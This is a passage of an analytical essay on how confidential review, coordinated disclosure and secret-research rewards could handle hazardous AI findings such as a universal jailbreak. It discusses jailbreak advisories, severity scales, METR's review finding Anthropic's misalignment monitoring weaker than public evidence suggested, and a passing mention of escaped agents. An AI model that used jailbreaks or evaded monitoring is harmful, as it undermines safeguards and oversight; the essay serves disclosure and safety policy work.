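The student's paper would probably come under these rules too, because it reports tests of help with biological weapons. Confidential review is better suited to showing that a safeguard fails than that it holds, so she would have an easier case to make than a company. A panel that watched her method succeed on 20 random requests would have good evidence that it works. But a panel that looked through a company's 2,400 questions and found no dangerous answers couldn't rule out dangerous answers to questions the company didn't ask.

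If no panel could see her recipe, her claim would fall into the restricted tier. She could mention the jailbreak as background, but the paper couldn't depend on it. That seems like the right rule for evidence, since the botulinum papers show how a claim can go wrong when few people can test it. But the rule would be harsh if the only obstacle to review were a shortage of reviewers.

Companies might respond to stricter rules by publishing elsewhere, as they already do with many safety reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. This is plausible for research papers, but a company doesn't need a conference's approval to release a model. A doctoral student needs conference papers to get a job, so the rules would constrain her more than the companies they are mainly meant for.

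### What METR saw that the public could not

Some AI companies already let outsiders review confidential safety evidence, though not on behalf of a journal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one. METR, the non-profit that also investigated the escaped agents at OpenAI, reviewed the internal version of the section on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend.

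Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They had less faith in the company's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the public report could not have concluded.

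Two more reviews followed on 5 November, after Anthropic had given METR much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. They disagreed partly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private wording on this point. Anthropic said publicly that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two, with the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close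 to two Anthropic thought the factor was.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa quotes METR as admitting that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

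Those reasons include both public safety and business, and outsiders can't tell how much weight each had. But METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A journal could easily adopt this practice. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) assessed the redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements with the report. The last test would be especially useful for a paper on a jailbreak, because a referee who had read the full version could state publicly whether the missing part would change a reader's mind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*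 (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, did roughly this in one sentence, stating that, apart from what it noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

### Leaks and rival reviewers

Each person who reads a dangerous recipe could leak it, and an organisation that collects recipes becomes a target. METR (2026) described two of its own security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

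Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that reviewers read the material only on a secure system that records who opened it and allows no local copies. This protects large files fairly well but is weaker for a jailbreak that a reviewer can remember, because the system records who read it but not whom they told.

A conference therefore has to weigh the benefit of another reviewer's opinion against the added risk of a leak. Suppose each reviewer reaches the right verdict 80 per cent of the time, has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the recipe, and acts independently of the others.

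| Reviewers | Chance that the majority is right | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 80% | 1% |
| **3** | 90% | 3% |
| **5** | 94% | 5% |
| **7** | 97% | 7% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. Going from one reviewer to three halves the chance of a wrong verdict, while going from five to seven adds the same risk of a leak for a much smaller gain in accuracy. Experts in a small field also tend to share blind spots, so the later reviewers would probably help even less than in the table. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a single expert approve less sensitive material but require the full panel of five to seven for anything about weapons, cyberattacks or deception by models, so the most people would see the most dangerous material. For a jailbreak that a tester can check by running it, three reviewers might be a better compromise.

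A reviewer who is competing with the student on similar jailbreaks could delay her paper or use her idea to reach the next result first. Authors in every field face this risk, but a preprint usually protects them by showing publicly that they had the idea first. The student can get similar protection by publishing a hash commitment before she submits.

The conflict-of-interest rules that Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest mostly target reviewers who might be too friendly. Panel members would have to withdraw if they had written a paper with an author in the past five years, recently taken money from the author's organisation, held a significant stake in it, or had close family working there. A stranger who was about to publish a rival jailbreak would pass all these tests. The panel would receive the material without the authors' names, which might keep grudges out of the review but would not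 stop a reviewer from taking the idea.

One remedy would be to ask each reviewer, before they open the student's file, to make a hash commitment to any unpublished work of their own on the subject. This would let reviewers prove later that they already had the same method, and without a commitment they would find it hard to claim that they had thought of it independently.

### Too few experts, and too close to the companies

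Strict conflict-of-interest rules also shrink an already small pool of reviewers. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each confidential review would take 40 to 60 hours, shared among the panel, and they would start with no more than five papers at a time. Five papers would take 200 to 300 hours, and fifty would take 2,000 to 3,000. Each panel member would spend only about six to twelve hours on a paper, which may be enough to check someone else's tests but is not much time to design new ones.

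One proposal for finding more reviewers is to spread the work among government AI institutes, independent evaluators and secure university laboratories, and to let industry researchers advise the panel without a vote. The conference would choose each paper's reviewers, so that authors couldn't seek out lenient ones, and would compare verdicts from different institutions. These measures would help, although many of the institutions would be hiring from the same few hundred people.

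Reviewers may also depend on the company whose model they are judging. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges says a financial auditor in the same position would probably have to step aside.

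METR's October review, published about a month later, is some evidence to the contrary. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, which was plainly critical, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions. However, the review agreed with Anthropic on the main point, that the risk was low, and nobody knows what the company would have done with a review that reached the opposite conclusion. The later terms gave METR sole control over its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could still refuse individual requests for evidence, and METR never tried the unreleased models itself.

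Funding rules solve only part of this problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude an evaluator that gets most of its money from one AI developer, but a financially independent evaluator can still need the company's goodwill to see anything. For a company's own safety claims, only a legal right of access would remove that dependence.

The student's reviewers would be better able to judge her work, since she would give them the evidence herself. They would need the company mainly to keep an unpatched copy of the model available for testing. If it refused, they could test the jailbreak on the public version until the company fixed it, unless the company suspended their accounts for asking prohibited questions.

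## Does coordinated disclosure reward finders without arming attackers?

The student will have to tell the companies about her jailbreak no matter who reviews it, because only they can block it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. People who find flaws in ordinary software have worked this way for decades, and a public record usually names them. The student would not get that public credit from a private email or a bounty with an NDA.

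### From silence to a deadline

A finder who publishes a software flaw as soon as she discovers it gives attackers the details before anyone has a fix. If she tells only the company, it may do nothing, because a fix costs money and customers can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites research at Carnegie Mellon University that found neither approach was best for society.

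The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at the same university, has passed reports from finders to software companies since 1988. At first it did not publish flaws that companies had left unfixed. According to a 2000 press report carried by the mailing list Information Security News, some well-known finders gave companies only a few hours' notice before publishing, while many others worked quietly with the company until it had a patch. That October, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, even if no patch existed.

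CERT/CC still normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it is reported. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that finders who see no responsible way to make a flaw public often publish it themselves to force the company to act. A deadline gives them a reason to wait. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system.

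A typical case now goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. The coordinator tells every company it believes the flaw affects, and gives them the finder's name unless she objects.
3. The companies prepare fixes while everyone keeps quiet.
4. After the fix or the deadline, the coordinator publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and thanks the finder by name.

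The flaw usually gets a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that each entry gives a publication date and the affected companies, and usually says who found the flaw. About 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. A finder can put these numbers on her CV, much as an academic lists papers. Large software companies can often assign the numbers for their own products, but CERT/CC can assign one if a company declines.

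Coordinated disclosure does the jobs of a journal at different times. A private report registers the finding, the company or coordinator certifies it by reproducing the flaw, and the finding is published only after users have had a chance to protect themselves.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies. Under its *90+30 policy*, a company has 90 days to release a patch. If it meets the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. A flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If the company misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90, unless the company has asked for a grace period of up to 14 days. When attackers are already using a flaw, the company gets seven days instead of 90.

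In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing each report of a flaw within about a week of making it. The announcements give the product, the company, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), who wrote about the change for Project Zero, was worried about flaws in components such as chips, because the chip maker may send a patch to the phone maker long before the phone's owner can install it.

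Such an entry is close to what the Royal Society's register offered, since it publicly records a date and leaves the contents for later. But on 3 November 2026, the log showed 30 open reports about Apple's image-handling software, so anyone who wanted to attack an iPhone could guess where to start looking. A similar entry for the student's jailbreak should therefore name the companies and the deadline but leave out the type of weakness.

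### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

Security Magazine quotes Project Zero as saying, shortly before a policy change in 2020, that companies fixed 97.7 per cent of its reported vulnerabilities within 90 days. But they might have been just as quick without a deadline.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the team's more recent log, lists 46 flaws that the team reported in 2026 and whose 90-day deadline had passed by 3 November. Companies had dealt with 37 on time and three more within 101 days. The other six were still open, five of them in Google's own Android software and Pixel phones.

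The timing of the fixes is better evidence that deadlines matter. Of the 40 completed fixes, 20 took less than 50 days, only two took between 50 and 69, and 15 took between 70 and 90. So many fixes would be unlikely to arrive just before the deadline if companies ignored it. The sample is small, though, and the fixes were not independent, since Samsung finished five on the same day. Some companies may also have had a fix ready early and felt no need to hurry. Nobody assigned deadlines at random, so we can't tell from the log how long the same fixes would have taken without one.

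### The first report wins

Many bug bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw. This is a priority rule, but the finder satisfies it by reporting the flaw privately to the company. If she waits, someone else may report it first, just as a scientist who delays a paper may be scooped, so she has an incentive to quickly tell the people who can fix the problem. For a hazardous finding, that is much better than a race to publish.

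The company has a conflict of interest because it both keeps the register and pays the prize. If it tells the student that somebody else reported her jailbreak a week earlier, she has no way to check. A hash commitment would prove when she had it, but not when the other report arrived. The company could solve this by publishing a hash of every report on the day it comes in, as Anthropic already does for flaws it finds in other people's software. If a finder disputed a decision, a neutral expert could then open the earlier report and check whether it described the same flaw.

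A finder also needs to know when she may disclose a flaw. Under its security bounty, Anthropic asks her not to reveal even that the flaw exists until the company gives her written permission. A fixed date protects her better, because she can publish then even if nobody has answered her.

### AI joins the race

AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can, which affects both bounties and deadlines. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding such flaws. Independent finders didn't get access. Mosk compared 13 of the organisations, before and after the launch, with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

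The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and took no longer to fix them. Attackers did not seem to benefit. The number of these firms' flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure did not change, and the share of flaws they used fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent before the launch. The most likely explanation is that attackers hadn't found most of the additional flaws.

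This is encouraging evidence that disclosure doesn't have to arm attackers, but it comes from large firms that can write a patch quickly. Mosk couldn't see whether users installed the patches. Anthropic also chose which firms took part, and the Chinese firms worked under different disclosure rules.

Outside finders who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were just as likely as before to be active in a given month. When a bounty pays only for the first report, a flaw that the company's own AI has already found earns an outsider nothing. If every company had such a model, outsiders would have fewer companies to switch to.

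Faster discovery is also a reason for shorter deadlines, like those Anthropic will adopt in January 2027, because attackers with a similar model may soon find the same flaw. Under the new policy, if a program's maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. But many programs depend on a few people, who will have less time for each report and may get many more reports. Anthropic therefore says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings.

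### A jailbreak in eight products

Coordinators have tried this system on jailbreaks. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods that worked with almost the same wording on several companies' models. One affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC told five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its advisory on 25 April, so most of the companies had 50 days to respond but X had only 17.

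The advisory names the finders of both jailbreaks, which a confidential bounty would not have done. One of them, David Kuzsmar, appears to have reported another jailbreak a few months earlier, but the advisory on that one, written by Christopher Cullen, lists him as Dave Kuszmar. A register that exists partly to give people credit should spell their names consistently.

The companies' responses were less satisfactory. CERT/CC says various companies sent statements and changed their services, but its page shows a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's design. CERT/CC reports receiving no statement from the other six companies, so readers can't tell which products were still vulnerable.

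CERT/CC also explained the general idea behind both jailbreaks, which was probably reasonable because it rated them as low in severity on their own. For a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, a similar explanation of a few sentences could be enough for a skilled attacker to reproduce it.

### Two finders and one deadline

Suppose the student's universal jailbreak works on hosted models from companies A, B and C, and a security engineer independently finds it a month later. A coordinator with a 90-day deadline might handle the case as follows.

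| Day | What happens | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | The student publishes a hash commitment, then reports the jailbreak to the coordinator. | A code |
| **1** | The coordinator tells all three companies and a government AI institute. | Nothing new |
| **7** | The coordinator adds the case to its public log. | The companies' names and the deadline |
| **20** | Company A blocks the jailbreak. | Nothing new |
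| **34** | The engineer reports it to company B, which tells the coordinator. | Nothing new |
| **47** | Company B blocks it. | Nothing new |
| **83** | Company C blocks it, and the coordinator tests all three models again. | Nothing new |
| **90** | The coordinator publishes an advisory. | The class and severity of the jailbreak, each company's response time, both finders' names and the dates of their reports |

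The exact prompts stay with the coordinator. Project Zero would have waited until day 113 to publish, 30 days after the last fix, because it has to allow time for users to install patches. That delay isn't necessary for a hosted model. If company C had still not blocked the jailbreak by day 90, the advisory should have appeared anyway, with a note that the jailbreak still worked there but without the class.

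If rediscovery takes six months on average, the chance of a second finder within 90 days is about 39 per cent. The engineer knows as much as the student, and he never agreed to her embargo. If company B tells him that his report is a duplicate and worth nothing, he can post the jailbreak that evening and become the first to publish it.

The coordinator should therefore offer him something for keeping quiet until day 90, such as credit as an independent finder and a share of the bounty. His report should not restart the 90-day clock and move the deadline to day 124. If every new finder restarted the clock, a jailbreak that people kept finding could stay secret indefinitely.

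Paying second finders lets the student cheat by passing her recipe to a friend and having him report it too. If the two finders split a fixed sum, she gains no money, though the friend still gets undeserved credit. The companies' records can help detect this, since they may show when each person first tried the method. The coordinator would have to ask for them quickly, because Anthropic, for example, said in June 2026 that it required customer data from Claude Fable 5 to be kept for only 30 days.

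The engineer's report is also evidence that attackers could find the jailbreak soon. Suppose that on day 0 the coordinator thinks it equally likely that other people would need two years or two months, on average, to find it. The chance of a second report within 34 days is about 5 per cent if the average is two years, and 43 per cent if it is two months. The engineer's report therefore raises the probability of the two-month average from 50 to about 90 per cent. The coordinator should tell companies B and C to hurry, and may want to bring the deadline forward.

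### Building a clearinghouse

No organisation yet handles jailbreaks in quite this way, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do so all year round. It would check who the finders are, grade their reports on a common scale with help from outside specialists, and tell all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help finders publish their work under their own names and pay them from a fund that the companies contribute to. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

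*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that could supply such a clearinghouse with reports. Before building it, the developers surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

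With FLARE-AI, the finder fills in one form with six required answers and chooses who should receive it. When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take part. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports can go to CERT/CC, whose experts can warn other affected companies, publish an advisory and issue a CVE number.

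FLARE-AI is convenient, but its form preselects likely recipients, which can include AI incident databases as well as developers. The student should send her recipe to very few people. If each of 12 recipients had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 per cent. It would be safer to send everyone else a report without the recipe. She could also download the finished report and hash it, which would give her a dated record that doesn't depend on any recipient.

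Companies can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers receive information about risks only if they also contribute some. This would give companies a reason to join, but it is a poor rule for urgent warnings, because most of the people at risk from a careless company's model had no part in its decision not to join.

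Some companies need the help much more than others. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a test of four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. A finder whose jailbreak was shared between companies under such an agreement would also want her name attached to it, since nobody outside the companies would otherwise know she had found it.

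### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

A coordinator needs to know how serious a jailbreak is before it can set a deadline. Anthropic's draft scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, has levels from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding the scores for four measures, including how many tasks the jailbreak works on and how easily someone can turn it into an attack. Graders may raise the final level, for instance because no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

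In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one that security researchers use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it considers a jailbreak's capability gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The system covers only hacking, so it would be no use for the student's biological jailbreak.

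The suspension of Fable 5 shows how disruptive a disagreement can be. The government's restrictions lasted from 12 to 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the disputed report came from researchers at Amazon, who had also got the model to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws it found. Anthropic then found that every other model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. A neutral coordinator could have run that comparison before anyone took the model offline.

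A common scale would not end such disputes, because somebody still has to apply it. Anthropic generally accepts other organisations' judgement of how severe the flaws it reports in their software are, and it grades the jailbreaks that outsiders report in Claude itself. In both cases, the organisation that a high score would embarrass decides the score. As a partial remedy, CERT/CC publishes the company's statement even when it contradicts CERT/CC's own assessment.

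### Flaws that nobody can close

Coordinated disclosure works best when everyone can agree that a flaw is fixed. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Its new filter for Fable 5 stopped the method in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. For a more dangerous jailbreak, 99 per cent might not be enough. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To prevent that, the company would have to notice the attacker and close the account before an attempt succeeded.

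The coordinator should define in advance what counts as a fix, perhaps by setting a maximum success rate for the original prompts and a set of variations on them. Project Zero's rule for incomplete patches would also help. Since 2020, Project Zero has added the remaining problem to the original report without granting a new deadline. Under the same rule, an AI company couldn't gain another 90 days by blocking one version of a jailbreak and leaving the next version open.

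A deadline has much less effect on a model that people have already downloaded, because its developer can't repair their copies. The student should still report a jailbreak that works on such a model, since companies that have built products on it can add their own filters and the developer can improve the next version. But the usual argument for publishing full details, that users can protect themselves once a patch exists, never applies. The advisory could appear on time with the finder's name and the severity, but it would have to omit the method for as long as people were using the model.

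### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography raises the same problem on a larger scale, because so many products depend on the same few methods. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature method that the US standards agency was considering, and reduced the expected work of breaking its smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The other was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. That version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten.

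Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and coordinated the announcement with them. It also gave advance copies to the US government and to companies. It then released both papers in full, along with code that demonstrates the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. Publishing all this carried little risk because nobody was using HAWK yet and the AES attack doesn't work on the full cipher. The announcement credits the model with most of the work and refers to the people involved only as Anthropic researchers, although two of them spent nearly a month checking that the AES attack was correct.

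A weakness in something people still use would be harder to handle. If an AI model found one in an outdated form of encryption, anyone still relying on it would have good reason to want a warning, but might be running old equipment that is hard to change.

Anthropic asks what researchers should do if an AI model finds an attack with an immediate effect on working systems, and says that academics, governments and companies need to answer that together. The usual disclosure deadlines would help little with a practical attack on the full version of AES, because no single company could issue a patch and replacing the cipher everywhere would take years. A coordinator would have to warn an enormous number of organisations, any of which might leak the attack, and the finders might wait most of their careers to publish it.

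## How can findings that stay secret be rewarded?

In January 1970, James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ showed in an internal report that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, which he and everyone around him had assumed was impossible. GCHQ didn't make his discovery public until December 1997, about a month after he died, so he never received public credit for it in his lifetime.

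Cryptographers now call the idea public-key cryptography, and most online payments rely on it. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. Ellis proved that such a system could exist but didn't know enough number theory to build one. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had joined GCHQ about six weeks earlier, worked out the basis of a method overnight. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers and publishes their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, and sends the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone who knows the two primes can recover the message, but finding them from N is extremely hard. Soon afterwards Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, found another way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

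### Credit that went to others

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published essentially the same method as Williamson's. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a version of Cocks's. The MIT team let the recipient choose the power, whereas Cocks had always used N, but Ellis calls the differences superficial in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says he learned of the rediscovery by reading *Scientific American* one lunchtime.

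The methods are now called Diffie–Hellman and RSA, after the people who published them. Diffie and Hellman also won the 2015 Turing Award and its $1 million prize, according to CISAC's *Stanford cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman win ACM A.M. Turing*. In *NY Times on history of public key crypto* (Wayner, 1997), Williamson said he had felt bad when others found the solution, but accepted this as a condition of government work. Hellman sympathised, but said "that's the agreement they made when they agreed to work in secret."

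Ellis could not claim his idea even in private. In *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner describes a memo Ellis wrote in 1982 about an evening in a Cheltenham pub with Diffie, who had heard rumours. When Diffie suddenly asked how Ellis had come to invent the technique, Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it. Diffie recalled to Wayner that within an hour of their meeting Ellis told him, "You did much more with this than we did."

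GCHQ finally released the work because Cocks was about to give a public talk on a related subject and expected awkward questions. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers recognised the three men's work in 2010, and the Royal Society elected Cocks a fellow in 2015. But some historians were unhappy with the evidence. Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, reports that GCHQ put the papers on its website but would not supply the originals, so nobody could check that the dates and wording were unchanged. A sealed copy in the Royal Society's safe would have settled the matter, though Diffie and other leading cryptographers accepted the claim without one.

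The discoverers who published also earned some of their greater fame, because publication let other people find uses for the method. GCHQ had decided that it was too demanding for the computers of the time, but by 1986 American engineers had put RSA into monitoring devices around a Soviet nuclear test site. One of the leading designers of such systems had first heard of the idea from *Scientific American*. No reward scheme can give secret discoverers credit for what others would have built on their work if it had been public.

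Ellis and his colleagues got recognition because outsiders published the same methods, which removed the reason for secrecy. For some AI findings, everyone should hope that outsiders never publish the same thing. Suppose the student's jailbreak works only on models that people have already downloaded, and a skilled attacker could reconstruct it from a one-sentence description of its class. No fix is coming and she can safely publish almost nothing, so she needs a reward she can receive while the finding stays secret.

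### Journals for people with clearance

Governments have the most experience of rewarding secret findings. Westwick's *Secret Science* (2000) describes how scientists in the American national laboratories built a classified community during the Cold War, with its own conferences, publications and committees. The best-known classified journal, the *Journal of Defense Research*, dates from 1969, according to the Black Vault. Its referees had security clearance, and it kept an archive for later researchers.

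A newer journal, the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, has published peer-reviewed papers on secret computer security research since 2013. Anyone can volunteer as a reviewer by email, but the issues are available only on classified networks, according to NITRD's *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering (JSCoRE)*. When the US National Security Agency (NSA) released the contents pages of the first three volumes, it blacked out many of the titles. A government audit report had already publicly cited one of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*. Researchers who publish in the journal can earn recognition from colleagues with clearance, but may not be able to tell a university the titles of their papers.

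Promotion can make up for this if a scientist stays. Cocks became GCHQ's chief mathematician. He says people there share half-finished ideas more readily than academics do, because they want the solution and don't much care whose it is. Credit still matters, though, and it can go to the wrong person. Ellis explained Williamson's method to colleagues so often that many of them thought it was Ellis's own, and he corrected them in his history.

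Secrecy also makes it harder for scientists to leave. *Working with Secrets*, a page of extracts chosen by the disarmament group LASG, quotes interviews with American weapons scientists from a 1990 book by Debra Rosenthal. They could not list classified projects on a public CV, and one said, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." A young weapons designer at Los Alamos complained that nobody reviewed his group's work, so people could do it very badly without anyone knowing. An academic can ask any expert in the world for help, but a small secret community, even one with its own journals, may not include the right one. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he had come to doubt the whole theory of public-key cryptography, and needed help from "someone who knows more number theory than myself".

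### Patents under a secrecy order

The US government can also impose secrecy on inventors outside government. If the head of a US agency thinks that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the application and the patent (Federal Register, 2025). The inventor keeps the original filing date, and examiners can continue to assess the application up to a point. In effect, the patent office registers the invention and partly certifies it, but does not disseminate it.

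Once the application would otherwise be ready for approval, the law also lets the inventor ask the agency to pay for the damage the order has caused and for any use the agency has made of the invention. If they can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest, according to the official text on govinfo. PolicyRisk's *Title 35, Patents* notes that people who made the invention while working full time for the government can't claim. Other inventors may also get nothing, and FindLaw's *IP Matter Involving Suit Against US Under Invention Secrecy Act* (2010) describes a case in which a court dismissed an inventor's claim over a sensor.

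AI companies could adopt the principle that whoever demands secrecy pays for it. A company that wanted the student to sign an open-ended NDA would compensate her for giving up publication, even if her finding did not qualify for its bounty. Having to pay might lead the company to ask for fewer such agreements.

### Substitutes for a published paper

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposes that AI companies keep withheld papers in an encrypted, time-stamped repository, each with a short "security statement" explaining why it was withheld. If another team publishes a similar enough finding, the company releases its own paper too. If nobody does within a set time, the researchers may choose to publish. Wasil and colleagues admit that the two teams would probably split the citations. Automatic release would also be risky for a jailbreak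 with no fix, because the company's paper might contain a detail that the other team's left out. And until release, the researcher gets no public credit for her work. The table lists four things that could help her sooner.

| Reward | Who must be trusted | What a junior researcher could show an employer |
|---|---|---|
| **Prize** | The judges, to compare findings fairly and keep them secret | Her name on a public list, with a short citation |
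| **Payment on severity** | Whoever grades the finding | A letter giving the grade and the amount |
| **Signed statement** | The reviewer who writes it | A dated expert opinion on her finding |
| **Panel that may see restricted work** | Every panel member, wherever she applies | The finding itself |

Prizes for secret work already exist. The NSA's Cryptologic Hall of Honor has inducted Ellis, Cocks and Williamson, and the daughters of another new member, Jack Mortick, said they didn't know many details of what he had done. But the NSA had by then chosen only 104 people out of hundreds of thousands, and it presumably honored most of them long after they did the work. A prize would help a doctoral student more if judges awarded several every year.

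Payment on severity could tempt people to look for dangers that nobody would otherwise have discovered. *Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists (Bad I.D.E.A)*, a forum post based on a few hours' thought, suggests allowing for the chance that somebody else would have made the finding. A simple version would pay

k × S × p

where S is the severity, p is the chance that someone else would have found it within, say, five years, and k converts the result into money. If the severity alone would earn $100,000, a finding with a 90 per cent chance of rediscovery would pay $90,000, and one with a 5 per cent chance would pay $5,000. The money would then go mostly to people who warn defenders about dangers that were coming anyway. The grader should estimate p as it stood on the day of the report, so that the finder can't increase her payment by leaking. Any estimate would be rough,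 and a company that graded its own bounty would have a reason to guess low.

A signed statement would probably help the student most. An independent reviewer would read her finding, have it tested, and write a statement for employers, such as: "By 3 March, working alone, she had found a new kind of weakness in a widely used model. We tested it and would have accepted a paper on it at a leading conference." A digital signature would show that the reviewer wrote the statement and that nobody had altered it. The reviewer could become too generous, as people who write references often do. Publishing how many findings received each grade would make that easier to notice.

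Letting employers read the finding gives them the best evidence but creates the greatest risk of a leak. If five people at each of ten universities read the student's work, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it, the figure Wasil and colleagues use as an illustration, the chance of at least one leak is about 22 per cent. It makes more sense for a single funder's panel to read the work before awarding the student a fellowship that she could take to any university.

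A laboratory that asks a junior researcher to work on something unpublishable could also let her spend half her time on a second project that she may publish, so that she doesn't depend on one secret result. Cocks helped set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, where mathematicians spend half their time on problems from GCHQ and can spend the other half on work they may publish. This arrangement is meant to be compatible with an academic career.

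### Weak results with a frightening label

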